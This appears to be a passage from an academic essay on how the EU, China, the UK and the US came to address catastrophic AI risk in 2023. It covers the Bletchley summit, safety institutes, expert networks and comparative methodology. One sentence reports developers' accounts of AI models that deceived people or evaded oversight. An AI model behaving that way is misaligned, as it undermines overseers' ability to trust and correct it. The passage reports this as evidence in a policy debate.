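The initiative may have been a reply to the summit, since a government that expects a rival to write the rules has a good reason to publish its own first. China had known about the summit since June, and its state media cared about the terms of its participation. In mid-September, China Daily's *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023) accused Britain of politicising AI. On the eve of the summit, observers quoted in Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023) called China indispensable and doubted that the meeting would achieve much.

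China's October initiative may also have been part of a policy it was pursuing independently of the summit. China had drafted rules on generative AI in April, two months before Sunak announced the summit. In August the BRICS group (then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) announced a study group on AI. A London School of Economics blog post presents both the study group and the October initiative as part of China's engagement with developing and non-Western countries, which the post describes as more decisive than Britain's. On this reading, China was addressing a different audience and would have done so without a British summit.

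The timing does not show which of these readings is correct, because the British draft, the new American chip rules and the Chinese initiative all appeared within a few days of one another in October. China could have been reacting to the chip rules, the summit or neither. A large diplomatic proposal takes more than a few days to prepare, so the initiative was probably not a direct reply to the chip rules or the British draft, though it could have been a reply to the summit itself.

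Most plausibly, China had its own reasons for proposing global rules, and the approaching summit made October a good time to publish them. Internal Chinese drafts from before June 2023 would suggest that China developed the proposal independently, and instructions to finish before Bletchley that the summit influenced it. Either way, the British chair's summary lists the initiative among the efforts that participants mentioned at the summit.

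China's domestic AI rules are a safer source than its diplomacy for comparing national responses in 2023. China completed the rules in July, before it was invited to the Bletchley summit. By October, its officials were writing for an audience that included the other governments in the comparison.

### How the institutes spread

The AI safety institutes are the clearest case of a policy spreading after Bletchley. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets measurement and technical standards. Japan, Singapore and the EU followed in early 2024, and Canada and South Korea announced plans.

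*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together because all three are technical government bodies that focus on the safety of advanced AI and cannot regulate. They also centre their work on safety evaluations, which test what a model can do in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

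Other governments kept testing as a function of their AI safety institutes but changed much of the rest. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, compares the institutes and shows how different they were in 2024.

| Body | Where it came from | Can it enforce rules? | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | The 2023 taskforce | No | £100 million |
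| US AI Safety Institute | New body within NIST | No | $10 million for 2024/25 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | New body within a government technology agency | No | Unclear |
| EU AI Office | Existing Commission structures | Yes, the AI Act | €46.5 million |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | Set up in 2022 | No | $37 million in 2022 |
| France's AI evaluation programme | Two existing public research bodies | No | Unclear |

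Singapore's centre is older than the British institute, so Singapore cannot have copied the organisation from Britain, though it may have borrowed the label and joined the group. The EU AI Office is an even weaker example of copying. Its original purpose was to carry out the AI Act, and the Centre for Future Generations reports that the Commission gave it a safety institute's duties only when the international network appeared. Counting both as new institutes would make the spread look faster than it was.

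The name "AI Safety Institute", the emphasis on testing and the idea that a government needs its own technical staff spread most easily. The name is the best evidence of borrowing, since governments acting separately would hardly all have chosen it. (The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to a later update to BABL AI's *U.S. Vice President Announces AI Initiatives* (2023).) Legal powers followed each government's existing approach. The EU had a law to enforce and the UK and the US did not, so the differences in power probably reflect domestic conditions.

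Cooperation and competition both played a part. British officials had offered at Bletchley to help other countries develop their own testing capability. The Centre for Future Generations also found that each country wanted to shape international AI governance according to its own vision. Learning from results can have contributed little at first, since the US announced its institute before the British one had tested anything under that name. It may have mattered more for governments that joined later in 2024.

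At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Raimondo launched an international network of AI safety institutes. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, and their experts planned to meet for the first time in San Francisco that November. CSIS described the network as an opportunity to extend American leadership, although the UK had set up the first institute. It also expected the network to help the US influence the detailed requirements that the EU still had to write for powerful models, almost all of which were American.

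Nine of the network's ten members had backed the testing statement on the second day at Bletchley. The exception was Kenya, which had signed only the declaration. Germany and Italy had backed the testing statement and signed the network's founding document, but did not become members. China, which later created a counterpart institute, was not a member either. The British guest list for one afternoon in November 2023 therefore closely predicts membership a year later. The invitations may not have caused membership, because Britain had invited close allies with technical expertise, and the US would probably have chosen similar partners. Either way, finding that members are mostly rich American allies with strong AI research would explain little about why governments create such institutes.

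Budgets are a better basis for comparing the two governments' responses than the institutes' names or functions, because a government can easily copy those but has to fund its institute itself. Britain gave its institute roughly ten times as much as the US gave its own, even though most of the leading developers are American. The US institute's money came through NIST and depended on Congress each year, whereas the British government had secured its institute's funding until 2030.

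## Shared experts, shared shocks and how to tell them from influence

Two governments can adopt similar AI policies without either paying attention to the other. On 4 May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic went to the White House, and 20 days later they met Rishi Sunak. If officials in Washington and London then worried about the same dangers, they may have heard about them from the same executives, and they had all seen ChatGPT as well.

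### Three explanations and what they predict

Governments may adopt similar policies because one government's policy influences another's, because the same advisers influence each government separately, or because each government reacts to the same event. In the last case, any appearance of influence between governments is spurious diffusion.

Suppose Sunak had never turned to AI safety. American policy might have been different if Britain had influenced it, but it would have been the same if both governments were responding to the same experts or the same shock. Nobody can run that experiment, so a researcher has to look for indirect evidence.

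| Explanation | Order of events | Wording | Governments left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence between governments | The second government acts after learning of the first one's plans | Phrases or legal terms from the first government's text | Those without contact do not follow, or follow late |
| Shared experts | Each government acts after its own briefings, whatever the others do | Phrases that the experts used before any government did | Those the experts did not reach respond differently |
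| Common shock | All act soon after the event, the best prepared first | The same subject in each government's own vocabulary | Even isolated governments respond, if the event reached them |

These are only tendencies. Officials can read a foreign law or an expert's open letter, so a government left out of every meeting may still borrow ideas. The explanations also combine. After a shock, officials look for experts, the experts recommend a policy, and the first government to adopt it becomes an example for the rest. Asking which explanation accounts for each part of a policy is therefore more useful than picking one for all of it.

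### The network of 2023

The standard account of shared advisers is the political scientist Peter Haas's *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). It defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical programme. They gain influence when officials cannot interpret a technical problem themselves, as happened with the ozone layer. Some members then get posts in ministries or international secretariats, where their views can become routine. Haas also described an indirect route, in which experts persuade one government, which then persuades others.

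In 2023, people who were worried about advanced AI first addressed the public. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, signed it. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a one-sentence statement putting the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, joined 350 experts in signing the statement, according to *OpenAI's Altman embarks on global charm offensive with AI regulators* (Newman, Miller and Hughes, 2023). Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also signed it.

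By then company heads had met national leaders. The White House (2023) lists Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google among those at its meeting of 4 May. Sunak met company heads on 24 May.

The US-EU meeting in Luleå followed on 31 May. Altman took part in the talks, according to an AFP report in The Star, *EU, US to ready voluntary AI code of conduct*. *Fourth EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council Ministerial Stakeholder Event Report* (Ford, 2023), the official account of the public panels, lists Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, but not Altman. Both can be right if Altman met officials away from the panel. Ford also reports that Margrethe Vestager announced the voluntary code of conduct in her opening remarks, before any of the invited experts spoke, so nothing they said on stage can have prompted it.

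Other advisers worked closer to the centre of government. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff who led the work on Biden's executive order, invited Tristan Harris and two colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that Reed had helped set up in 2018. In Britain, Matthew Clifford took leave from Entrepreneur First, his investment company, to work for Sunak. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), a briefing by the campaign group The Citizens, points out that two co-founders of DeepMind had invested in Entrepreneur First. Lazzaro (2023) reported that the charitable funder Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington, who worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

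| Adviser | US | UK | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | White House, 4 May; Senate hearing, May | Sunak, 24 May | Luleå, 31 May; Commission president, 1 June | – |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | White House, 4 May | Sunak, 24 May | Luleå panel, 31 May | – |
| Google and Google DeepMind | Pichai at the White House, 4 May | Head of Google DeepMind with Sunak, 24 May | Pichai in Brussels, May | – |
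| Microsoft | Nadella at the White House, 4 May | Smith at the Bletchley summit, November | Smith on the Luleå panel, 31 May | – |
| Tristan Harris | Reed, spring | – | – | – |
| Open Philanthropy's fellows | Congress and agencies | – | – | – |
| Matthew Clifford | – | Sunak's representative for the summit | – | – |
| Yoshua Bengio | Senate hearing, 25 July | Led the report that Britain commissioned | – | Worked with Chinese scientists on the report |
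| Zeng Yi | – | Advised on Bengio's report | – | Member of a national AI governance committee |

The table is not exhaustive, so a dash does not rule out contact. It still shows that three companies had contact with all three Western governments within about a month. Their executives do not appear in the column for China, where the link was through Chinese scientists.

Much of that link came from dialogues between scientists. In October 2023 prominent Chinese researchers and Western colleagues signed a letter in Oxford calling for coordinated action against uncontrolled AI development. Science|Business reported that in the week of the Bletchley summit, Chinese and Western experts also warned that advanced systems might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. After the summit Bengio led the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review commissioned by the British government.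 Zeng sat on its advisory panel, and the writing team included Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes discussions on AI safety.

The network only partly fits Haas's definition. Its members believed that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and many wanted testing in response, but they had no settled standards for judging evidence. Amodei told the panel in Luleå that the technology combined fast progress with poor measurement. Altman and Amodei also had companies to run. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most research on epistemic communities had focused narrowly on groups of scientists, which would leave out the people who met the most national leaders in 2023.

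### What the advisers changed

Executives can meet a leader without persuading them. The May meetings allow a rough comparison, because two governments heard from largely the same companies within three weeks and each published a summary. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) mentions risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The American summary lists safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but does not mention existential risk. The executives may have said different things in the two capitals, but it is more likely that officials in each kept what suited them. Shared advice can therefore leave governments with different language, as influence can.

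One detail suggests that expert advice passed from Reed to Biden. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed, reports that Harris's group told him new tools would soon mimic a human voice from three seconds of speech. When Biden signed the order, Boak and O'Brien reported that he had been struck by the same figure. It was in the news at the time, so Biden may have learned it elsewhere, but a specific number is better evidence that the advice reached him than a general worry about fakes. The experts who reached Reed were not all from the circle concerned with extinction. His main fear was that people would no longer know what was real, and he said the White House was "just as worried about what scammers can do" as about home-made bioweapons.

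The companies' July commitments have a clearer source. At the May meeting, the White House told the four companies to return in a month with ideas for rules to govern them. Reed's office then worked with them on the text. In London, also in May, the executives discussed with Sunak the "voluntary actions that labs are considering". The G7 code later took up every subject in the American commitments, so some apparent European borrowing from Washington began as the companies' own suggestions. The White House still mattered because it turned those suggestions into a public text that other governments could use.

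Governments also turned advice down. On 22 May Altman proposed an international agency for "superintelligence", modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, and he also asked the Senate for a new federal regulator. Neither existed by the end of the year. Japan was the first stop on his world tour, and within weeks its privacy commission had issued guidance to OpenAI about sensitive personal data. Altman was still proposing an international body in June 2026, when he suggested a forum to set global standards for advanced models at a lunch with G7 leaders, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

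### Sound evidence or one-sided advice

On a favourable reading, the network did what Haas would expect of experts and told officials something true that they could not have worked out for themselves. Amodei argued in Luleå that even if regulators took different approaches, they should be "operating from the same base of facts". If they were, similar policies are no more suspicious than similar advice from doctors who have read the same trial. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the evidence for catastrophic risks as inconclusive but growing, and cites developers' own reports of models that deceived people or evaded oversight. Most of those reports came after 2023, so they help the experts' reputation more than they explain why officials believed the experts at the time.

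Critics think the advice was one-sided. Gemma Galdon-Clavell, who audits algorithms and shared the stage with Amodei, said generative AI was distracting people from "the current actual harms of AI systems", Newman and colleagues reported. Daniel Gillblad of AI Sweden made the same complaint about talk of existential risk. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society group that takes long-term risks seriously, argues that the schools of thought behind these narratives receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. The Bletchley guest list gives the complaint some support. Science|Business found that of the 46 universities, think tanks and research centres Britain invited, one was in the EU and three were in Quebec.

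A hostile article, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, goes further and claims that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, heavily shaped Biden's order after taking money from Open Philanthropy. If RAND's researchers supplied the order's rules on powerful models, their work would explain those rules without any influence from the British summit. Both this claim and the claim that the rules came from Britain would need dated drafts to support them.

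Critics also disagree about whom the bias helps. Emily Tucker of Georgetown University's Center on Privacy & Technology thought Altman wanted to "co-opt the regulatory process" for his own company. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, thought the money had turned Americans against the industry. According to Fortune (2025), he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of one funder. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work on AI's risks and benefits.

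Three governments that accept the same expert's judgement count as one judgement and three decisions to trust it, whether the network gave officials sound evidence or the views of people with money and access. The distinction matters a great deal for explaining the earlier neglect. Officials may previously have lacked information if the evidence was sound, but otherwise they may have lacked only contact with those people. Both explanations predict the same meetings, so lists of meetings cannot show which is right. Evidence of what officials asked, checked and rejected would be more useful.

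### ChatGPT and the reflection problem

ChatGPT is the best candidate for a common shock. It caught EU officials off guard, and they scrambled to add rules on generative AI to a law they were already negotiating, according to Courthouse News. The European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology council* (2023) presents the Luleå panel as a response to the recent acceleration of generative AI. In Washington that summer, members of Biden's cabinet tried ChatGPT for themselves, and one asked it to make a bioweapon. (It couldn't.)

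Everyone agrees that ChatGPT mattered, but it is much harder to say how much of each government's response was a reaction to ChatGPT and how much was a reaction to other governments' reactions. The economist Charles Manski calls this the reflection problem. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he imagines someone watching a person and a mirror image move almost simultaneously. The person could be causing the image to move, the image could be causing the person to move, or something else could be causing both. The observer could not tell which by watching for longer, and would have to know something about mirrors.

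A simplified version of the model in Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, shows why. Let y be the strength of a government's response, ȳ the average response in the group of governments it watches, and z the alarm that ChatGPT itself caused there. Then, leaving out random variation,

y = βȳ + γz

where β measures how far the government follows the group and γ how strongly it reacts to the event. If ChatGPT alarmed every member equally, they all respond equally, so y = ȳ. Solving for ȳ gives

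ȳ = γz / (1 − β)

The response is 2z both when γ = 2 and β = 0 and when γ = 1 and β = 0.5. In the first case no government responds to what the others do, while in the second, half of every response comes from following the group. Both cases produce the same data, so adding more governments that felt the same shock would not help tell them apart.

To separate β from γ, a researcher needs several groups of governments that differ on average, with members that the shock affected to different degrees. The researcher also has to know in advance which governments each one watches, such as whether Britain compared itself with Washington, Brussels or both, because Manski proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal this. A weaker but more honest option, which Manski recommends, is to give a range. The direct share of the response in this model is 1 − β. If we assume that β lies between 0 and 0.5, ChatGPT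 directly accounts for at least half of the response, and possibly all of it, but this conclusion depends mostly on the assumed range.

The shock was not equal everywhere, which helps a little in telling it from influence. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the British government still called specific action on foundation models premature, but by June it was organising a summit. ChatGPT alone had evidently not been enough to change its position by March. GPT-4, the open letter, the G7 summit and the meeting with company heads all came at about that time or soon after, which favours a shock combined with advice or influence. A delayed reaction is also possible, since a white paper takes months to write. China blocks ordinary citizens from using many foreign AI products, but its government had draft rules ready within five months of ChatGPT's release, so news of the release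 was apparently enough to prompt action. However, those rules were mostly about political content, and the governments that took up catastrophic risk were the ones that the company heads visited. This pattern fits a shock that set the timing and advisers who affected the content, though China had regulated online content long before ChatGPT and might have ignored the same visitors.

### Why going first proves little

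Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that timing is not a reliable way to identify influence either, even though a cause should come before its effect. In their example, Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Ian may be copying Joey, or they may have become friends because both enjoy danger. They may also both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it is collapsing and jumping is safer than staying.

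The second possibility is homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Suppose a taste for danger brought Ian and Joey together, but nobody has measured it. Joey's jump is evidence that he has this taste. Because they are friends, it is also evidence that Ian shares it and is likely to jump. Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's future behaviour even if Joey has no influence on him. Shalizi and Thomas proved that without strong assumptions, no amount of observational data can separate homophily from influence.

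Shalizi and Thomas also tested a popular solution to the problem. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, so Joey's past should predict Ian's behaviour better than Ian's past predicts Joey's. They simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anyone. The estimates still differed in the direction that influence would produce in about 77% of 5,000 runs, compared with the roughly 50% expected from an unbiased test.

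Britain turned its taskforce towards safety in June 2023, and the White House announced the company commitments in July. The two governments were in close contact, so the first step could have encouraged the second. But if both were unusually ready to take technology executives seriously, that would explain why they talked to each other about AI and also why both acted. Governments with close ties also tend to share surroundings, a separate complication that *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls environmental confounding. For example, British and American officials read much of the same news about the same products.

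In another simulation, Shalizi and Thomas reproduced the false attribution that Galton's problem causes. They gave people a fixed trait and an unrelated choice, and let them copy their neighbours, who mostly had the same trait. The trait soon predicted the choice, but in one run the association was statistically significant in one direction and later in the other.

One remedy is to find a third party that is just as similar but could not have influenced the outcome, and see how well its behaviour predicts that outcome. For Britain this would be a government as close to the AI companies as the American one, whose plans British officials knew nothing about, and there is no obvious candidate. The other remedy is to measure the hidden trait, which requires knowledge of the particular people and institutions involved.

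### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

China is a better test of the expert network, because it was outside the G7 and the White House's consultations. If ideas about catastrophic risk reached Chinese institutions anyway, scientists are a likelier route than allied governments. In February 2025, at the Paris AI summit, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they described as China's version of an AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues reconstructed CnAISDA's history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports.

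Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risk since the late 2010s. In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control. The idea was therefore present in China before the 2023 network formed, but the network gave it more standing. Singer and colleagues argue that the extinction statement and the invitation to Bletchley made AI safety a legitimate subject for Chinese policy, though one that ranked below economic growth.

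The idea of an AI safety institute came from abroad. No sign of a Chinese one appeared until June 2024, when Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, raised the subject at a conference in Beijing and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. In July the Communist Party's leadership included a system for supervising AI safety among its goals for the next five years. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then began presenting themselves as the Chinese institute. That September, Zeng showed the United Nations a slide naming a national network, which launched five months later.

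CnAISDA appeared more than two years after ChatGPT and 15 months after the British and American institutes, which rules out a common shock as the main cause. Influence between governments fits, because the foreign institutes gave Chinese experts something to match. Shared experts also fit as an explanation, because the people who built CnAISDA, including Zeng, Xue and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, had signed international warnings about AI.

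Comparing France and India with China helps to separate the effect of shared experts from that of government influence. France and India both announced their own institutes in January 2025. France belongs to the G7, India had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and the White House had consulted both on the company commitments. Yet neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. China had the weakest official ties of the three, but the launch document for its institute, CnAISDA, kept the original concern and called for early warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks". This suggests that the concern spread through particular scientists more than through government channels. However, three countries are a very small sample, and CnAISDA was designed for foreign audiences, so it had good reason to use their vocabulary.

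CnAISDA's form owes more to Chinese politics. It is a coalition of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua, so the government did not have to choose a winner among them. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. As of June 2025, the association had an English-only website and did not test models itself, though some of its members did. Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff or budget for it, while the British institute had more than 100 full-time staff.

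The network had thus crossed the geopolitical divide through people, language and an organisation, but it is less clear whether it had changed what Chinese developers must do. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic safety commitments that resemble the ones foreign developers made at the Seoul summit. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks" and called for monitoring and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think the experts behind CnAISDA may have influenced the leadership, but judge that the government backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

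## What four cases can and cannot show

With only four cases, a comparison of the EU, China, the UK and the US would be weak even if their governments had never been in contact. The nineteenth-century philosopher who set out the logic behind such comparisons thought it could not work for nations.

### Agreement and difference

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill described several ways to find causes by comparing cases, and two of them underlie most small-N research. In the method of agreement, a researcher collects cases with the same outcome and looks for the only circumstance they share. In the method of difference, the researcher finds two cases with different outcomes that are alike in every circumstance except one. Either way, the researcher concludes that this circumstance is the cause of the outcome, or at least connected with it.

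Modern research designs relax these conditions. In a "most similar" design, researchers compare countries that share many background traits, leaving few differences that could explain the outcome. In a "most different" design, they compare countries with little in common and look for a process that occurs in all of them. Collier (1993) reports in *The Comparative Method* that Adam Przeworski and Henry Teune, who named the designs, preferred the second. They thought even well-matched countries differ in too many ways for a researcher to settle on one explanation.

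Mill's methods can be applied to the governments of 2023 using three yes-or-no conditions, which are rough proxies for a visible warning, capable institutions and economic rivalry.

- **Company briefings:** heads of leading AI companies met the government's leaders in May or early June 2023.
- **Legal route:** the government had a pending AI bill or an existing power that it could use on AI companies, such as the American Defense Production Act.
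- **Home developers:** companies with headquarters there build some of the most capable models. Most such models come from the US and China, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, so the UK counts as a no.

The outcome is whether the government used catastrophic-risk framing in a policy text it wrote in 2023, alone or with others. For the EU, that text is the G7 code.

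| Government | Company briefings | Legal route | Home developers | Catastrophic-risk framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| UK | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under both methods, company briefings appear to have led governments to use catastrophic-risk framing. The EU, the UK and the US all used this framing, and company briefings are the only condition they share. The US and China both had a legal route and home developers, but China had no company briefings and did not use the framing.

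Mill would have rejected this conclusion. He argued that no two nations could differ only in their trade policy, because whatever made their policies differ would be another difference between them. The US and China match in the table only because it leaves out their political systems, alliances and almost everything else about them.

Mill objected to using the method of agreement on social outcomes because they have many causes. When he introduced his methods, he had assumed for simplicity that each effect has only one. But Britain may have adopted the framing because Sunak took a personal interest, and the US because AI had alarmed Biden. A researcher using the method of agreement would still attribute both decisions to something the two governments happened to share.

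In *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method*, Lijphart (1971) thought Mill's standard too strict but saw much the same weakness, which he summed up as "many variables, small number of cases". To separate the effect of company briefings from that of home developers, a researcher has to compare governments that are alike in home developers. That leaves two governments in each group, and controlling for one more condition leaves almost nothing to compare. Lijphart suggested adding cases, merging variables that measure much the same thing, and choosing closely matched cases. It is hard to add cases that are also closely matched, because few countries are alike. He also recommended comparing one country with itself at different dates.

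### Four doubtful assumptions

The sociologist Stanley Lieberson argued in *Small N's and big conclusions* (1991) that researchers who apply Mill's methods to a few cases have to assume that a cause always produces its effect, that there is only one cause, that causes do not interact, and that the measurements contain no errors. He considered these assumptions normally inappropriate for social processes.

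Two causes interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), gives an example from chemistry: permanganate and oxalic acid form carbon dioxide together, but neither does so alone. Similarly, company briefings might change policy only where officials have the expertise to follow them up.

A single measurement error could ruin the comparison. The table lists no company briefings in China only because none were reported. If Chinese leaders did meet the heads of leading AI companies that spring, China and the US had the same conditions but different outcomes, and nothing in the table could explain the difference.

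The assumption that a cause always produces its effect also matters a great deal, as a dispute about revolutions shows. Theda Skocpol had argued, from the revolutions in France, Russia and China, that foreign threats help cause revolutions. Barbara Geddes checked this claim against Latin American history. She found seven serious defeats without a revolution, two revolutions without a defeat and only one revolution that followed a defeat. As a strict law, Skocpol's claim fails. But Sekhon used the same data to estimate probabilities. A revolution followed about 1 in 8 defeats, compared with about 1 in 18 twenty-year periods without a defeat, so foreign threats may have made revolution likelier. (Weak states may also attract both invaders and revolutionaries, in which case the threat itself might have had no effect.)

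Nobody can make a similar estimate for the governments of 2023. Only China lacked company briefings, and it did not use catastrophic-risk framing. One case is too few to estimate how likely a government without briefings would be to use that framing.

### Sixteen rules that fit

Even if all the entries are correct and causes always produce their effects, the table fits many explanations. Each explanation can be written as a rule that states, for every combination of conditions, whether it leads to catastrophic-risk framing. Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. The four governments show the outcome for four of these combinations, and a rule can give either answer for each of the other four, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit the table perfectly.

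The EU, China, the UK and the US fit more than one rule about when governments frame AI as a catastrophic risk. One rule is that governments use this framing if companies have briefed them. Another is that they use it if they have been briefed or have no home developers. A third is that they use it if they have been briefed, unless they have home developers and no legal route. These rules make the same predictions for the four cases but can differ for other governments. Sixteen rules based on these three conditions fit the four cases. For a government with no briefings, home developers or legal route, eight of them predict catastrophic-risk framing and eight predict that there will be none.

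Including all five candidate causes of the earlier neglect would give 32 possible combinations, of which 28 would be unobserved. The number of rules that fit the four cases would be 2²⁸, or 268,435,456.

Some conditions will also match the outcome by chance. There are 16 ways to fill in a yes-or-no column for four governments, and two of them fit the outcome perfectly, one because it is identical and the other because it is the exact opposite. A condition unrelated to the outcome, with each entry equally likely to be yes or no, therefore has a 1 in 8 chance of looking like a perfect explanation. With five such conditions, all independent, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − (7/8)⁵, or about 49%. With twenty, it is about 93%.

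Larger comparisons can have the same problem. In the APSA-CP Newsletter (1998), John Stephens describes a project on why democracies collapsed in interwar Europe. It covered more than 20 countries, but two of the researchers found over 60 characteristics that some theory had linked to collapse. Their analysis produced several solutions, some of which contradicted each other in theory.

### Assumptions that cut the number

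Researchers rarely take all 16 rules seriously, because many are odd. Most people would assume, for example, that a warning about catastrophe does not make a government less likely to mention catastrophe. Such assumptions can eliminate most of the rules, but the assumptions need support from outside the table.

| Assumption | Rules left | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | – |
| Each condition always works in the same direction, whichever that is | 10 | Evidence that no condition helps in some governments and hinders in others |
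| Home developers can only hinder, and the other conditions can only help | 6 | Evidence that governments play down risks to protect their own industry |
| At most two of the three conditions matter | 3 | Evidence from other cases that one condition has no effect |
| Every condition can only help | 1 | Evidence on the direction of all three effects |
| Only one condition matters | 1 | Evidence that the other two have no effect, alone or together |

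If each condition can only encourage catastrophic-risk framing, the only rule consistent with the four cases is that company briefings lead to it. Britain had only the briefings and used the framing, so any other government with briefings would be expected to use it too. China had both other conditions but no briefings, and it did not use the framing, so governments without briefings would not be expected to use it.

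However, home developers may hinder as well as help. They give a government access to people who understand the technology, but also an industry to protect. If we assume they can only hinder, six rules fit instead of one. The apparent certainty about company briefings therefore depends on assuming that home developers can only help, and four governments provide almost no evidence for that.

The assumption that only one condition matters is even harder to justify. Researchers often prefer the simplest explanation that fits, but Stephens points out in the APSA-CP Newsletter that this can lead them to the wrong cause. Suppose two separate causes each produce an outcome, and every case with the outcome also has some third trait. The third trait gives the simplest explanation even if it had no effect. Taking part in the G7 could be such a trait. The EU, the UK and the US all took part and China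 did not, so a G7 column would be identical to the one for company briefings, and the two explanations would be equally simple.

### A different outcome, a different cause

Now suppose the researcher wants to explain binding duties on AI companies instead of catastrophic-risk framing. By the end of 2023 the EU, China and the US had issued or agreed on such duties, and the UK had not. The outcome column changes, but the three conditions stay the same.

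Mill's methods again give a clear answer, but the apparent cause is now a legal route instead of company briefings, although no fact about any government has changed. A legal route is now the only condition that the three governments with the outcome share. The EU and the UK both had company briefings and no home developers, and they differ only in the legal route.

This result is also less informative than it looks, because a government with a legal route, meaning a bill or a suitable power ready, has already done most of what imposing duties requires. Sixteen rules still fit the four cases. Six of them now remain even if we assume that each condition can only make binding duties more likely, because none of the four governments had a legal route without at least one of the other two conditions. One of the six is an interaction, in which a legal route leads to binding duties only if a government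 also has company briefings or home developers.

Smaller changes in coding matter too. If signing the Bletchley Declaration counts as using catastrophic-risk framing, all four governments used it and there is no difference to explain. If only domestic measures count, a strict researcher might change the EU's entry from yes to no, because the AI Act's term is "systemic risk". No single condition would then match the outcome.

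"Binding duties" is also a loose category. It covers Chinese security assessments of services that could sway public opinion, American reports on training runs and European tests of powerful models. Collier discusses Giovanni Sartori's warning about conceptual stretching, in which researchers apply a concept to so many cases that part of its meaning no longer fits them. A narrower outcome, such as a legal duty to evaluate powerful models, would apply only to the EU.

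A researcher could reasonably choose either catastrophic-risk framing or binding duties as the outcome to explain, but should do so before seeing which cause the results support. Catastrophic-risk framing is closer to the original puzzle of earlier neglect, although governments can easily copy one another's language. Binding duties are harder to adopt, but China's had little to do with catastrophe.

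### Which governments count

The EU is an awkward case because it takes part in the G7 alongside three of its members, France, Germany and Italy. Counting all four would count the AI Act four times, while counting only the EU would hide the disagreements among member states that helped delay the negotiations. The best unit of comparison depends on the outcome being studied. The EU is the best unit for binding law, because the AI Act is one decision. France could be a separate case in a comparison of bodies that test AI models, because it has its own evaluation programme.

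Hanson and Kopstein (2005) argue in *Regime Type and Diffusion in Comparative Politics Methodology* that researchers have to account for diffusion when they design a study. For 2023, researchers would have to determine which governments made their decisions independently of one another before filling in any table.

People compare these four governments because they are powerful or did something notable about AI in 2023. Mahoney and Terrie (2007), in *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science*, defend choosing cases by their outcomes when the researcher wants to explain those particular outcomes and has included every relevant case. This defence applies to the question of why Britain held a summit, but not to why governments in general neglected catastrophic risk, because the comparison leaves out most governments.

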